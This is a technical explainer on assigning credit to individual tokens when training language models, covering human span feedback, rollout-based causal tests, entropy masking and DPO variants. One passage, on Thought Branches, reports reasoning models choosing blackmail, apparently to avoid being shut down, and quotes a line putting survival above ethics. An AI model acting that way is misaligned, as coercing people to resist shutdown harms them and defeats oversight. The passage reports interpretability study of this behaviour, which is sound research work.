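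$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

The weights $w_k$ set how much each error type counts. They were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. The last term penalizes the policy for drifting far from its initial model, $\pi_{\text{init}}$. PPO then computes advantages from the rewards.

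Suppose a model answers the paracetamol question with: "Paracetamol is a common painkiller, sold in most pharmacies. Adults should take no more than 8 g a day." Both halves of the first sentence are true but irrelevant. The answer also leaves out the warning for people under 50 kg, for which the completeness model might give −1. Leaving aside the drift term, the rewards are:

| Token | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Total |
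|---|---|---|---|---|
| The comma | −0.3 | | | −0.3 |
| First full stop | −0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.2 |
| Last full stop | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

The penalty for the wrong dose falls on a full stop, even if the worker marked only "8 g". PPO passes it back to earlier tokens. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the setting Wu and colleagues used, "8" directly receives 81% of the penalty and "Adults" receives 60%, if each word is one token. The value network has to learn that the digit was the error.

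The workers decided what counted as an error, and the researchers set the weight for each type. They fixed the weight for facts at 0.5, tried values from 0 to 0.5 for the other two, and kept a combination that let all three rewards rise during training. They did not consider how much harm each type of error could do. Correcting "8 g" to "4 g" raises the total by 1.0, while replacing the two irrelevant phrases with relevant ones raises it by 1.2. A wrong date for the drug's invention would lower the total as much as the wrong dose does.

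The choice also affects the answers. Lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 made answers 46% longer. The share of sentences that the fact model passed rose from 76% to 86%, but the share of phrases that the relevance model passed fell from 64% to 43%.

With the standard weights, the scheme did modestly better than training on overall preferences, and annotation took about six minutes per question for both. People comparing the two models' answers preferred the new scheme's 30.5% of the time and the other's 24.5%, and called the rest ties. The fact model passed 81.6% of sentences from the model trained with the new scheme, compared with 78.1% after preference training and 74.9% before either kind of training. These experiments used only T5-large, which was a small model even by 2023 standards.

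A second experiment separates the placing of rewards from their content more cleanly. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using an existing toxicity classifier as the scorer. One version of the model received a single score at the end. The other received, after each sentence, the drop in toxicity since the sentence before. If $C$ is the classifier's score, these drops add up to

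$$\sum_j \big[C(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}) - C(y_1,\dots,y_j)\big] = C(\text{start}) - C(y),$$

which differs from the single score only by a constant. Both models were therefore working towards the same total, and only the timing of the reward differed. For each prompt the researchers sampled four texts and took the worst toxicity score. The average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single score and 0.081 with sentence scores. They tuned the drift penalty separately for each version, so some of the gap may come from that.

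### Span labels since 2025

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked in an 8-billion-parameter model's answers and ticked reasons. The model then rewrote each answer one disliked span at a time, and each new version became the preferred half of a training pair with the version before it. This produced 1,303 pairs from 277 answers. Marking spans as well as choosing the better answer took annotators only 9% longer than choosing alone.

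In head-to-head comparisons judged by people, the resulting model had a chess-style rating of 1634, against 1465 for a model trained on ordinary choices between answers. But a model trained on a single pair per answer, the original and the fully rewritten version, came close at 1612. The experiment also didn't test having the model rewrite its answers without human marks, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the marks and how much from the rewriting.

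Human marks can also be used to train a scorer for new text. In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used marked hallucinations, which are statements that the source document doesn't support. Adding the marks to plain yes-or-no labels improved the scorer's overlap with human-marked text from 44.4% to 50.4%, but its ability to tell which answers contained a hallucination barely changed, from 77.4% to 78.1%. When they trained a policy, they turned the marks back into one score for the whole answer. An answer scored 1 if the scorer flagged nothing, and otherwise minus the flagged share of the text. If only "8 g" were flagged in a 300-character answer, the answer would score −0.01.

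In other recent methods, a language model does the marking. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) uses one to check each sentence of the reasoning against evidence. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) starts from a rubric, a list of requirements such as "give the limit in grams". A language model marks the text that bears on each requirement, and a smaller model learns from these marks to give every token a relevance score between 0 and 1. Relevant tokens then gain credit if the answer meets the requirement and lose it if not. *CoCA* (2026) also divides the credit for each requirement among tokens, while keeping the average of that credit over the answer fixed.

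Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BALTO*, aim the penalty at the wrong words themselves. In answers to questions about financial documents, they found that hallucinated tokens made up only 2.8% of the text on average. Their method has a language model list the factual claims in an answer, check each against the source and, where a claim fails, pick out the smallest wrong part. If there are $N^-$ wrong tokens and $N^+$ tokens in supported claims, the advantages are

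$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the token is wrong} \\ N^-/N^+ & \text{if it belongs to a supported claim} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose an answer about paracetamol says "no more than 8 g", where "8 g" is wrong, and has 20 tokens in supported claims. The tokens "8" and "g" each get −1, the 20 supported tokens each get +0.1, and the words "no more than" get 0. The total is zero, so the update shifts probability from the wrong content to the supported claims without suppressing the whole answer. An answer with no errors gets no credit, because rewarding every true claim would encourage padding.

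On the financial questions, the method raised the share of answers without hallucinations from 34.6% to 92.5% for an 8-billion-parameter model. The best whole-answer reward reached 91.7%, so precise marking added little on that measure. It did keep more of the content, with 57.9% of answers informative enough compared with the untrained model's, versus 51.1% for the whole-answer reward. A separate judge model compared the method's answers with those of rival reinforcement learning methods on two datasets and two model sizes, and the rival won less than half the time in 11 of 12 comparisons. But a smaller model lost information in so many answers that its untrained version scored higher on two of three datasets when Li and colleagues multiplied the hallucination-free share by the informative share.

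The method worked better with precise marking. The combined score on the financial questions fell from 53.6 to 38.6 when the whole false claim was penalised instead of only its wrong part. It fell to 48.7 when a fifth of the wrong tokens were missed, and to 33.2 when a fifth of the supported tokens were marked as wrong. The false alarms lowered the score more than the misses did, but there were also many more of them. In an answer with 30 wrong tokens and 300 supported ones, these rates would produce 6 misses and 60 false alarms.

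People checked the marking model's work on 90 samples. The model found 92.4% of the false claims, but only 81.3% of the claims it flagged were false, so nearly one penalty in five is based on a claim that the source supports.

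## The view that importance is a causal effect to be measured

On the causal view, a token matters only to the extent that changing it changes the result. Measuring its importance therefore means changing it and comparing the results, rather than judging it by reading, as people who mark errors do.

Suppose a model answering the paracetamol question has written "no more than". A tester adds "4", lets the model finish the answer ten times, and finds nine of the ten acceptable. The tester then goes back to the same point, adds "8" instead, and samples ten more. Only one is acceptable, because it continues with "tablets of 500 mg". The estimated effect of writing "4" instead of "8" is

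$$\hat\Delta = \frac{9}{10} - \frac{1}{10} = 0.8.$$

With so few rollouts, the standard error is about 0.13, so the true effect could plausibly be as low as 0.55. The effect compares two particular tokens, unlike a token's advantage.

The method is attractive because nobody has to define a step or decide what counts as a mistake. The tester only needs to recognise an acceptable answer, and the method can pick out tokens that look harmless to a reader. Language models also suit this kind of experiment unusually well, because a tester can restart a model from the same text as often as the budget allows, whereas a doctor can't give one patient two different treatments from the same starting point. The method does need an easy and reliable way to grade thousands of rollouts, which is why most of the experiments use mathematics problems with known answers.

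### Critical tokens

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, applied the test to wrong solutions written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They sampled 64 continuations after each token and counted how many reached the right answer. They defined the critical token as the first one after which none of the 64 succeeded, provided that fewer than 5% succeeded after each later token. In their main example, the critical token is "owed". Replacing it with "paid" makes the model much more likely to get the right answer.

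They found a critical token in all 100 wrong solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, and in 99 of 100 wrong solutions to GSM8K's school problems. This is less informative than it sounds, because almost every continuation fails by the end of a wrong solution, so there has to be some first point after which none recovers. Zero successes in 64 continuations is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4.6%.

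Their replacement test gives stronger evidence. They went back to the critical token, forbade it, and let the model choose another. About 30% of the new continuations were right, and for more than 90% of the problems, at least one of 64 continuations was right. Changing a random token might also help, because it gives the model another try. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) controls for this when testing its own method of picking critical tokens. On 100 wrong solutions, replacing the chosen tokens raised accuracy significantly more than replacing random ones.

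Critical tokens are often not the ones people mark as errors. Lin and colleagues compared the two and found that they differed in 65% of the GSM8K solutions and 87% of the MATH solutions. In 56 of the MATH solutions, the critical token came before the marked error, so the model was already bound to fail before it wrote anything a reader would call wrong. In another 31, it came after the error, so the model could still have recovered from its mistake. The mismatch doesn't show that either method is faulty, because a teacher correcting the solution needs the error, while a trainer who wants fewer wrong answers may get more from an earlier critical token.

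### Scoring steps by where they lead

Sampling can also replace the human labels used to train process reward models. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. A second model, the "completer", finishes the solution eight times from the end of each step. A "hard" label is 1 if any completion is right and 0 otherwise, and a "soft" label is the share that are right. They mostly used hard labels, which were easier to train on and produced reward models about as good as soft labels did.

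They checked the labels against 160 steps they had marked by hand. With four completions per step from a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels were right 86% of the time, but more completions made them worse, as the definition implies. If a bad step still leads to the right answer one time in ten, as the "8" does in the paracetamol example, its chance of getting a good label is $1 - 0.9^N$ for $N$ completions, which is 34% for four, 57% for eight and over 99% for 64. Soft labels don't have this problem, and they came closer to the human labels as $N$ grew.

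The labels worked well in training. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model solved 28.6% of MATH problems before reinforcement learning, 31.3% after training with a scorer for whole answers and 33.0% after training with the step scorer. The step scorer was also better at choosing among finished MATH solutions than a scorer trained on OpenAI's human step labels. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to having four times as much data. They also point out that the human labels covered solutions by GPT-4, while the test used solutions by other models, so the comparison doesn't show that automatic labels are better in themselves.

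A label of this kind measures how promising the solution is after a step, not how much the step changed its prospects. After a fatal error, every later step gets a 0, even if its reasoning is sound. Using these labels as rewards also counts the same expected success repeatedly, the problem Jia and colleagues identified in their analysis of step rewards.

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, use the change instead. Their method keeps PPO but replaces its value network with sampling. At the start of each reasoning step, the current policy writes $K$ continuations, nine by default, and their average reward estimates the value:

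$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k), \qquad \hat A_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t),$$

where $\eta_k$ is the $k$-th continuation and $s_{t+1}$ is the state at the end of the step. All tokens in a step share its advantage. Most steps turned out to have an advantage close to zero, which supports the idea that only a few places in an answer decide the result.

Estimating a probability of 0.5 from nine continuations gives a standard error of 0.17, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.24. That second error is often larger than the effect of a single step. But the errors have no systematic direction, so they average out over the many answers used in training.

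The value network that VinePPO replaces made a worse kind of error, often rating hopeless states as promising and promising states as hopeless. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated near-true values from 256 continuations per step, then tested how well each method could pick the best of five possible next steps. PPO's network was barely better than chance for most of the training, although it had looked well trained by the standard measure. This fits DeepSeek's finding that PPO improved when it relied less on the value network, and it suggests that methods that give every token equal credit have done well partly because the usual alternative was so poor.

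VinePPO beat both PPO and GRPO on GSM8K and MATH, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. Its training rounds took up to five times as long as PPO's for the smaller model and twice as long for the larger one. But it needed far fewer rounds, so it reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time for the smaller model and two-thirds for the larger.

### Searching for pivotal tokens

Testing every token is wasteful if most of them have no effect. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a faster search, which estimates the chance of success at the beginning and end of a stretch of text. If the two estimates differ by less than a threshold, the search skips the stretch. Otherwise it splits the stretch and repeats the test on each part, until it reaches single tokens. In a 500-token answer with one decisive token, this takes about ten estimates instead of 500.

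The search can miss tokens whose effects cancel. If one token raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8 and a later one lowers it back to 0.3, the chance is the same at both ends of the stretch, so the search skips it. The search finds every pivotal token only if the chance of success moves more or less steadily in one direction.

One of the report's examples shows such a rise and fall. GPT-4o began a mathematics problem with a 31% chance of success. Success became likely after it wrote "negative", which had a probability of 0.31, instead of the most probable token, "product", at 0.66. Soon afterwards it wrote "(a", which had a probability of only 0.12, and this put the solution at risk again. These two unlikely tokens changed the chance of success in opposite directions, and many other unlikely tokens in the answer made little difference to it.

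Microsoft turned the pivotal tokens into training pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preferred and rejected texts without a separate reward model. The two texts in each pair have the same opening and differ only in the next token. Microsoft used only questions that the model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare when a question is very easy or very hard.

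Many rejected tokens were not mistakes. In one algebra problem, the model could cross-multiply or multiply both sides by each denominator in turn. Both methods are valid, so a person marking errors would have had no reason to prefer either, but this model was more likely to finish correctly if it cross-multiplied.

After this stage, Phi-4's score on MATH rose from 77.1 to 80.5, and its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 47.3 to 53.6. With ordinary DPO on whole answers instead of the pivotal-token stage, the model scored 77.6 on MATH and 52.4 on GPQA. The two stages used different questions, and a language model judged the whole answers, so the difference in scores doesn't isolate the benefit of targeting single tokens.

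### Effects of whole sentences

Reasoning models write long texts and often change their minds, so some researchers test sentences instead. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, took ten hard mathematics problems and one right and one wrong solution to each from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. At each sentence $S_i$ they restarted the model 100 times from just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence $T_i$ and continued to an answer. They kept only the rollouts in which $T_i$ differed clearly in meaning from $S_i$, and compared the answers with those from rollouts that kept $S_i$:

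$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big].$$

Here $p(A)$ is the distribution of final answers with the original sentence, $p(A')$ is the distribution without it, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is never negative, so a sentence that makes the correct answer more likely can score as high as one that makes it less likely.

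Sentences that set a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the largest effects, while those that carried out calculations had small effects, presumably because the plan had already determined what the model would calculate. An older test gives the opposite ranking because it interrupts the model after each sentence and forces an immediate answer, which makes the calculations appear to matter most.

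One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. A base-16 digit normally takes four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the leading 6 takes only three, so the answer is 19. The model was on track to answer 20, and its chance of answering correctly fell between sentences 6 and 12. In sentence 13 it switched to a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and that chance jumped. The forced-answer test did not detect the jump because the model had not yet carried out the plan.

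The measured effect of deleting a sentence will be too small if the model makes the same point later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore resamples repeatedly until the idea stays out of the rest of the text. It tests this in a scenario where reasoning models sometimes choose to blackmail someone, apparently to avoid being shut down. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" were easy to remove, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects. Someone checking the reasoning for danger signs would mark the statement about survival, and might be right to treat it as a warning. But training a model not to write it would probably do little to prevent the blackmail.

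### What the measurements cost

If an answer has $T$ tokens and a tester samples $K$ continuations after each one, the average continuation is about $T/2$ tokens long. The tester therefore generates about $KT^2/2$ tokens in total, which grows with the square of the answer's length.

| Method | What it tests | Continuations at each point | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Every token | 64 | About 581,000 extra tokens per answer on GSM8K and 7.6 million on MATH |
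| Wang and colleagues | Every step | 8 | 80 continuations for a ten-step solution |
| Kazemnejad and colleagues | Every step | 9 | Training rounds up to 2 or 5 times as long as PPO's, depending on the model |
| *Phi-4 Technical Report* | Stretches, then single tokens | 529 in the GPT-4o example | About 10 points to find one pivotal token among 500 |
| Bogdan and colleagues | Every sentence | 100 | Roughly 30 million tokens per solution |

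Sampling 64 continuations after every token of a reasoning model's 23,000-token answer would generate about 17 billion tokens. Sampling nine continuations after every 50-token step would generate about 48 million, some 2,000 times the length of the answer. Testing every token is therefore a research tool, and the methods meant for training use steps, a search or an approximation that needs less compute. Lin and colleagues switched to an approximation when they labelled training data.

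### Effects that no single token has

Changing one token at a time can mislead when tokens matter only in combination. Suppose a grader checks only that an answer allows no more than 4 g of paracetamol a day. "4 tablets of 500 mg", "8 tablets of 500 mg" and "4 g" all pass, but "8 g" fails. If the answer is "4 tablets of 500 mg", changing only the number or only the unit has no effect on the grade. If the answer is "8 g", correcting either one fixes it completely, so each seems responsible for the whole loss, and the two effects add up to twice the loss.

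The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members, settles the double counting. It adds the parts one at a time in every possible order and averages what each contributes when it arrives:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ parts and $v(S)$ is the result with only the parts in $S$ in place. In the example, the change of number and the change of unit each do the damage in one of the two orders, so each gets half the blame. The credits always sum to the total, parts with equal contributions get equal credit, and parts that never change anything get none.

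Zhang describes a 2025 method called SCAR that treats the segments of an answer as the team. Exact values require a score for every subset of segments, and twenty segments have about a million subsets, so SCAR estimates the values from a sample. It is also hard to decide what an answer looks like with a segment missing. The model generated the later segments based on the earlier ones, so removing a segment may leave a text that the model would never produce.

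Influence can also be spread across a text, with no single decisive place. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a line of reasoning that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, added longer and longer openings of that reasoning, and let the model finish. The wrong answer usually became more common gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. A search for tokens with large effects would find little in such a text, although the text as a whole clearly changed the answer.

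### Relative to what?

The 0.8 in the paracetamol example isn't a property of the digit alone. Zhang writes the effect in a form that makes its other ingredients explicit:

$$\Delta_u(q;\rho) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau^{u \leftarrow a}) - R(\tau^{u \leftarrow a'}) \,\big|\, z\big], \qquad a' \sim q.$$

Here $u$ is the place in the text, $a$ is what the model wrote there, and $a'$ is a replacement drawn from the distribution $q$. $R$ is the reward for the finished text $\tau$, and $z$ is the complete state just before the change. The symbol $\rho$ covers everything that happens afterwards, including which model continues, how the sampling works and who grades the result.

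Changing any of these can change the number:

- **The replacement.** Compared with "4", the "8" has an effect of −0.8. Compared with "10", after which no continuation is acceptable, it has an effect of +0.1 and looks helpful.
- **The model that continues.** A more careful model might almost always follow "8" with "tablets of 500 mg", and the effect would nearly vanish.
- **The grader.** If the grader insists on a limit in grams, the one acceptable continuation after "8" fails too, and the effect grows to −0.9.

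Experiments show the first two dependences. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern into a model's reasoning. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other models or contexts changed the rate of blackmail very little, and the model often ignored or overrode them. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects and sometimes stopped the blackmail entirely. A tester who used only the first kind would have concluded that the reasoning hardly mattered. In *Math-Shepherd*, larger completers gave labels closer to human judgement, and a completer that had not trained on the test questions gave noticeably worse labels.

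This is not always a defect. A trainer wants to know how a token affects the policy being trained, so that policy is the right one to continue the text. The problem arises when someone treats the result as a fact about the text itself. A patient who reads "8 g" doesn't sample continuations from the model, so a low measured effect doesn't show that the token matters little to the patient.

Zhang gives two propositions about when such an effect can be measured. The first describes a case where it can. Suppose a tester restores exactly the same state before each branch, both actions are possible in that state, and both branches use the same continuing policy, grader and other conditions. Then the average difference in reward between the branches is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta_u(q;\rho)$. Whether the branches share random numbers affects the noise in the estimate but not the value it converges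 to.

The second proposition concerns people who have only a log of the text, the action and the result. Imagine an agent that looks up drug limits in a database. The database has two modes, equally common. The agent can see which mode is active, but the log doesn't record it. In mode 1 the agent always sends query 1, in mode 0 it always sends query 0, and every lookup succeeds. Two different worlds would produce this log:

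| | Query 1 works in | Query 0 works in | Average effect of query 1 over query 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | Both modes | Mode 0 only | +1/2 |
| World B | Mode 1 only | Both modes | −1/2 |

The log is the same in both cases, so even an unlimited amount of logged data can't show whether query 1 is better or worse. To find out, the analyst would have to restore the database's mode and try the other query, or justify further assumptions about how the agent chose.

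This is a serious obstacle for agents, because their environment often contains things the log leaves out. It seems much less serious for a model that only writes text, because the text so far determines almost everything about what the model will do next. VinePPO and the critical-token methods rely on this when they feed the opening of an answer back into the model and treat the result as the original state.

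### Replay noise

*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, June 2026) tested that assumption. While a model writes, its software stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in the KV cache. Feeding the text in again recomputes them, and the new values differ slightly. Computers round as they add, so the order of additions affects the last digits, and that order depends on how the software groups requests and whether it processes tokens together or one by one. When two next tokens are almost equally likely, these small differences can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

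Matteson took answers to GSM8K problems and picked places where the model's two favourite tokens had similar probabilities. At each place the experiment estimated the effect of the chosen token compared with the best alternative, usually from four continuations of each. It did this three times with the same random seeds:

1. It resumed from the stored state that the model had actually passed through.
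2. It repeated the identical requests, to see how much the results vary by themselves.
3. It cleared the store and fed the text in again, as a study starting from saved text would.

The comparison counts how often an estimate changed between positive, zero and negative, among places where at least one estimate was not zero. In the main setting, the identical repeat differed from the first pass on 15.1% of estimates, and the re-fed version differed on 33.8%. Across six settings and three models, identical repeats differed on 9 to 23% of estimates, and re-feeding added 14 to 28 percentage points. Under a stricter count that included only places where the first estimate was not zero, re-feeding added 7 to 21 points.

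Most of the changes were between zero and a small effect. With four continuations on each side, estimates move in steps of a quarter, so one different answer can make a zero estimate nonzero. At most 6.2% of estimates switched between helpful and harmful with re-feeding, and almost as many did so between identical repeats in the worst setting.

The noise matters more when researchers use a cut-off to select critical tokens. Matteson selected every token with an estimated effect of at least 0.5 in either direction, and measured the overlap between two selections as the number of tokens in both divided by the number in either. Re-feeding gave an overlap with the original selection of 0.34 to 0.90, depending on the setting, while identical repeats gave 0.63 to 0.96. In the main setting, the overlap was 0.68 after re-feeding and 0.84 for identical repeats. If each selection had 100 tokens, about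 81 would be shared in the first case and 91 in the second. Using 16 continuations instead of four raised the overlap after re-feeding to 0.90.

Some inference software can fix this with "batch-invariant" routines, which add numbers in the same order regardless of how requests are grouped. When Matteson switched them on, all three passes agreed exactly at all 395 places tested. Matteson also develops a tool for saving model states, but recommends it second, after these routines. The experiment covers one dataset and one program. It tests only places where the model was undecided, so the disagreement rates would probably be lower for tokens in general. Some existing studies may have avoided the problem by accident, if their software still had the original state in its cache.

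An estimate can be exactly repeatable and still be inaccurate. With four continuations on each side, the standard error of an effect can be 0.35, so a different random seed could select quite different tokens. With 64 on each side, it is at most 0.09.

The noise from re-feeding had no detectable bias. In the main setting it averaged −0.011 (95% confidence interval −0.029 to +0.006). It therefore has little effect on results that average over many places, such as VinePPO's updates and the finding that planning sentences matter more than calculations. Showing that one token decided one answer requires many more rollouts, and a repeat of the same measurement to show how much the result varies between runs.

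## The view that the model's own signals show which tokens matter

A training run can cover billions of tokens, far more than people can mark or rollouts can test. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *T-REG* that people also find it hard to mark single tokens when an answer runs to thousands of them. But a model already computes a probability for every token it writes, and training also computes gradients. Some researchers therefore want to use these signals to estimate each token's importance with little extra computation.

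Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, support the idea with research on human reading. A predictable word gives readers little information, while an unexpected one may change how they understand the sentence, and a language model's probabilities measure how unexpected each word is. These signals also update as the model changes, which a person's marks don't. A model can also sometimes recognise a bad answer that it might have written, so it may already have the knowledge needed to find the error.

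Two imaginary models help to compare the signals. Both have just written "no more than" in reply to the paracetamol question. The well-informed model gives "4" a probability of 0.90 and "8" a probability of 0.10, so it occasionally writes "8" by mistake. The misinformed model gives "4" a probability of 0.03 and "8" a probability of 0.97. All their probabilities and scores, here and below, are invented.

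### Entropy

Entropy measures how widely the model's probabilities are spread over the possible next tokens:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v) \log p_t(v),$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the model is certain and rises as more tokens become plausible. Researchers use it to find forks, the places where a line of reasoning could go in several directions.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth were above 0.672. Entropy tended to be high for words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", and low for word endings and parts of formulas.

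One test of whether high-entropy tokens act as forks varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. Lowering the temperature at high-entropy positions reduced accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the other positions could turn the output into nonsense.

Their training method starts from DAPO, the variant of GRPO that averages over all tokens in a group. In each batch they find the threshold $\tau$ that a fifth of the tokens exceed, and drop the rest from the update:

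$$\frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \mathbb{1}[H_{i,t} \ge \tau]\;\ell_{i,t}.$$

Here $\ell_{i,t}$ is again the contribution of token $t$ in answer $i$, and its advantage still comes from the outcome reward for the whole answer. That reward determines whether the update raises or lowers the probabilities of the tokens selected by entropy.

They trained three sizes of Qwen3 base model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with the same settings for both methods. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers per question.

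| Model size | Trained on all tokens | Trained on the top 20% by entropy | Increase in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 53.7% | 54.2% | 37% |
| 14 billion | 61.4% | 64.4% | 61% |
| 32 billion | 66.6% | 70.7% | 24% |

The largest gain was on a 2025 competition, where the 32-billion-parameter model went from 45.6% to 56.7%. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on only the other 80% of tokens worked much worse than training on all tokens. Wang and colleagues think the method helps because it keeps the model exploring different routes for longer. The resulting models also wrote longer answers, so some of the gain may come from more reasoning per problem. The method also did better in a run with a Llama model, but both versions scored so low that Wang and colleagues call this result less convincing.

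On the paracetamol digit, the well-informed model has an entropy of

$$-(0.90 \ln 0.90 + 0.10 \ln 0.10) = 0.33,$$

and the misinformed model has 0.13. Both are well below 0.672, so the update would skip the digit. If "Well" is one of four equally likely opening words, the entropy there is $\ln 4 = 1.39$, and the update would include it. A choice between two tokens passes the threshold only if neither has a probability above about 0.6. The threshold depends on the batch and would be different for short factual answers, but digits inside formulas are among the tokens that usually have low entropy.

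Entropy at a position is also the same whichever token the model writes there, so the mask that skips a wrong "8" skips the "4" in the model's correct answers too. Training could still reduce the error by changing an earlier fork, such as by making the model more likely to begin with "In grams".

### The implicit reward in DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method Microsoft used with its pivotal tokens, starts from a common goal in training on preferences, which is to earn a high reward without drifting far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it was before this stage:

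$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

For any reward $r$, the best policy has a known form, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The policy can therefore stand in for the reward model. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which turns the logarithm into a sum over tokens. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, DPO lowers the loss

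$$-\log \sigma\Big(\sum_t \hat r(y^+_t) - \sum_t \hat r(y^-_t)\Big), \qquad \hat r(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{p_t}{p_t^{\text{ref}}}.$$

Here $p_t$ and $p_t^{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to token $y_t$, and $\hat r(y_t)$ is the token's implicit reward, which is positive if training made the token more likely and negative if less likely. Zhou and colleagues describe DPO as redistributing the reward for the whole answer among its tokens, though this may not be the only division that fits the preferences.

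Suppose that in one training pair "no more than 4 g a day" is preferred to "no more than 8 g a day", and $\beta$ is 0.1. In the well-informed model, training might lower the probability of "8" from 0.10 to 0.02 and raise that of "4" from 0.90 to 0.98. The implicit reward of "8" is then $0.1 \ln 0.2 = -0.16$, and that of "4" is only +0.01, because its probability had little room to rise. In the misinformed model, "8" might fall from 0.97 to 0.60 and "4" rise from 0.03 to 0.40, which gives rewards of −0.05 and +0.26. The probabilities of words such as "no" and "day" barely change, so their rewards are about zero, and in both models the signal is largest in size on the digit.

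The implicit reward can show which tokens matter only after training, because the policy and the reference start as the same model and every implicit reward is zero. It also depends on the data. If no pair's preference had depended on a dose, the digit's probability might never have changed.

DPO's loss gives every token's term the same weight. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *TIS-DPO*, use the implicit reward to change that. They first train two contrasting models. One, $\pi^+$, learns from the preference data by ordinary DPO. The other, $\pi^-$, learns from the same data with the labels swapped, so it favours the worse answers. The weight of a token comes from the ratio of the probabilities that the two models give it:

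$$w_t = \exp\Big(\mu \cdot \mathrm{clip}\Big(\log \frac{\pi^+(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi^-(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},\, -0.5,\, 1.5\Big)\Big).$$

The method sets $\mu$ to 1 in preferred answers and −1 in rejected ones. A third round of training then uses DPO with each token's log-ratio multiplied by its weight. The clipping keeps a few extreme ratios from dominating.

The justification for the weights starts from an ideal dataset in which the next token has the same expected reward at every position in a preferred answer, and likewise for rejected answers. Equal weights would be right for such data. The weights use importance sampling to correct for the difference between real data and this ideal. The proof that the correction is unbiased uses the true token rewards, which the two models only estimate in practice.

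For the well-informed starting model, $\pi^+$ might give "8" a probability of 0.02 and $\pi^-$ might give it 0.40. The log-ratio is −3.0, which clipping raises to −0.5, so the wrong digit gets a weight of $e^{0.5} = 1.65$ in the rejected answer. For the misinformed model, $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ might give "4" probabilities of 0.40 and 0.01, so the "4" in the preferred answer gets the maximum weight of 4.48. A neutral word gets a weight of 1. In rejected answers, the clipping limits keep a bad token's weight from exceeding 1.65 but let a good token's weight fall to 0.22, so errors stand out partly because the rule reduces the penalty on good tokens.

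Liu and colleagues tested the method mainly on safety. When they trained Llama 2 7B on one set of safety preferences, a safety classifier passed 96.7% of the model's answers with their method, compared with 74.4% with DPO and 79.8% with the best rival method. For Mistral 7B, the share was 98.7% with their method and 81.2% with DPO. Helpfulness scores changed little on this dataset.

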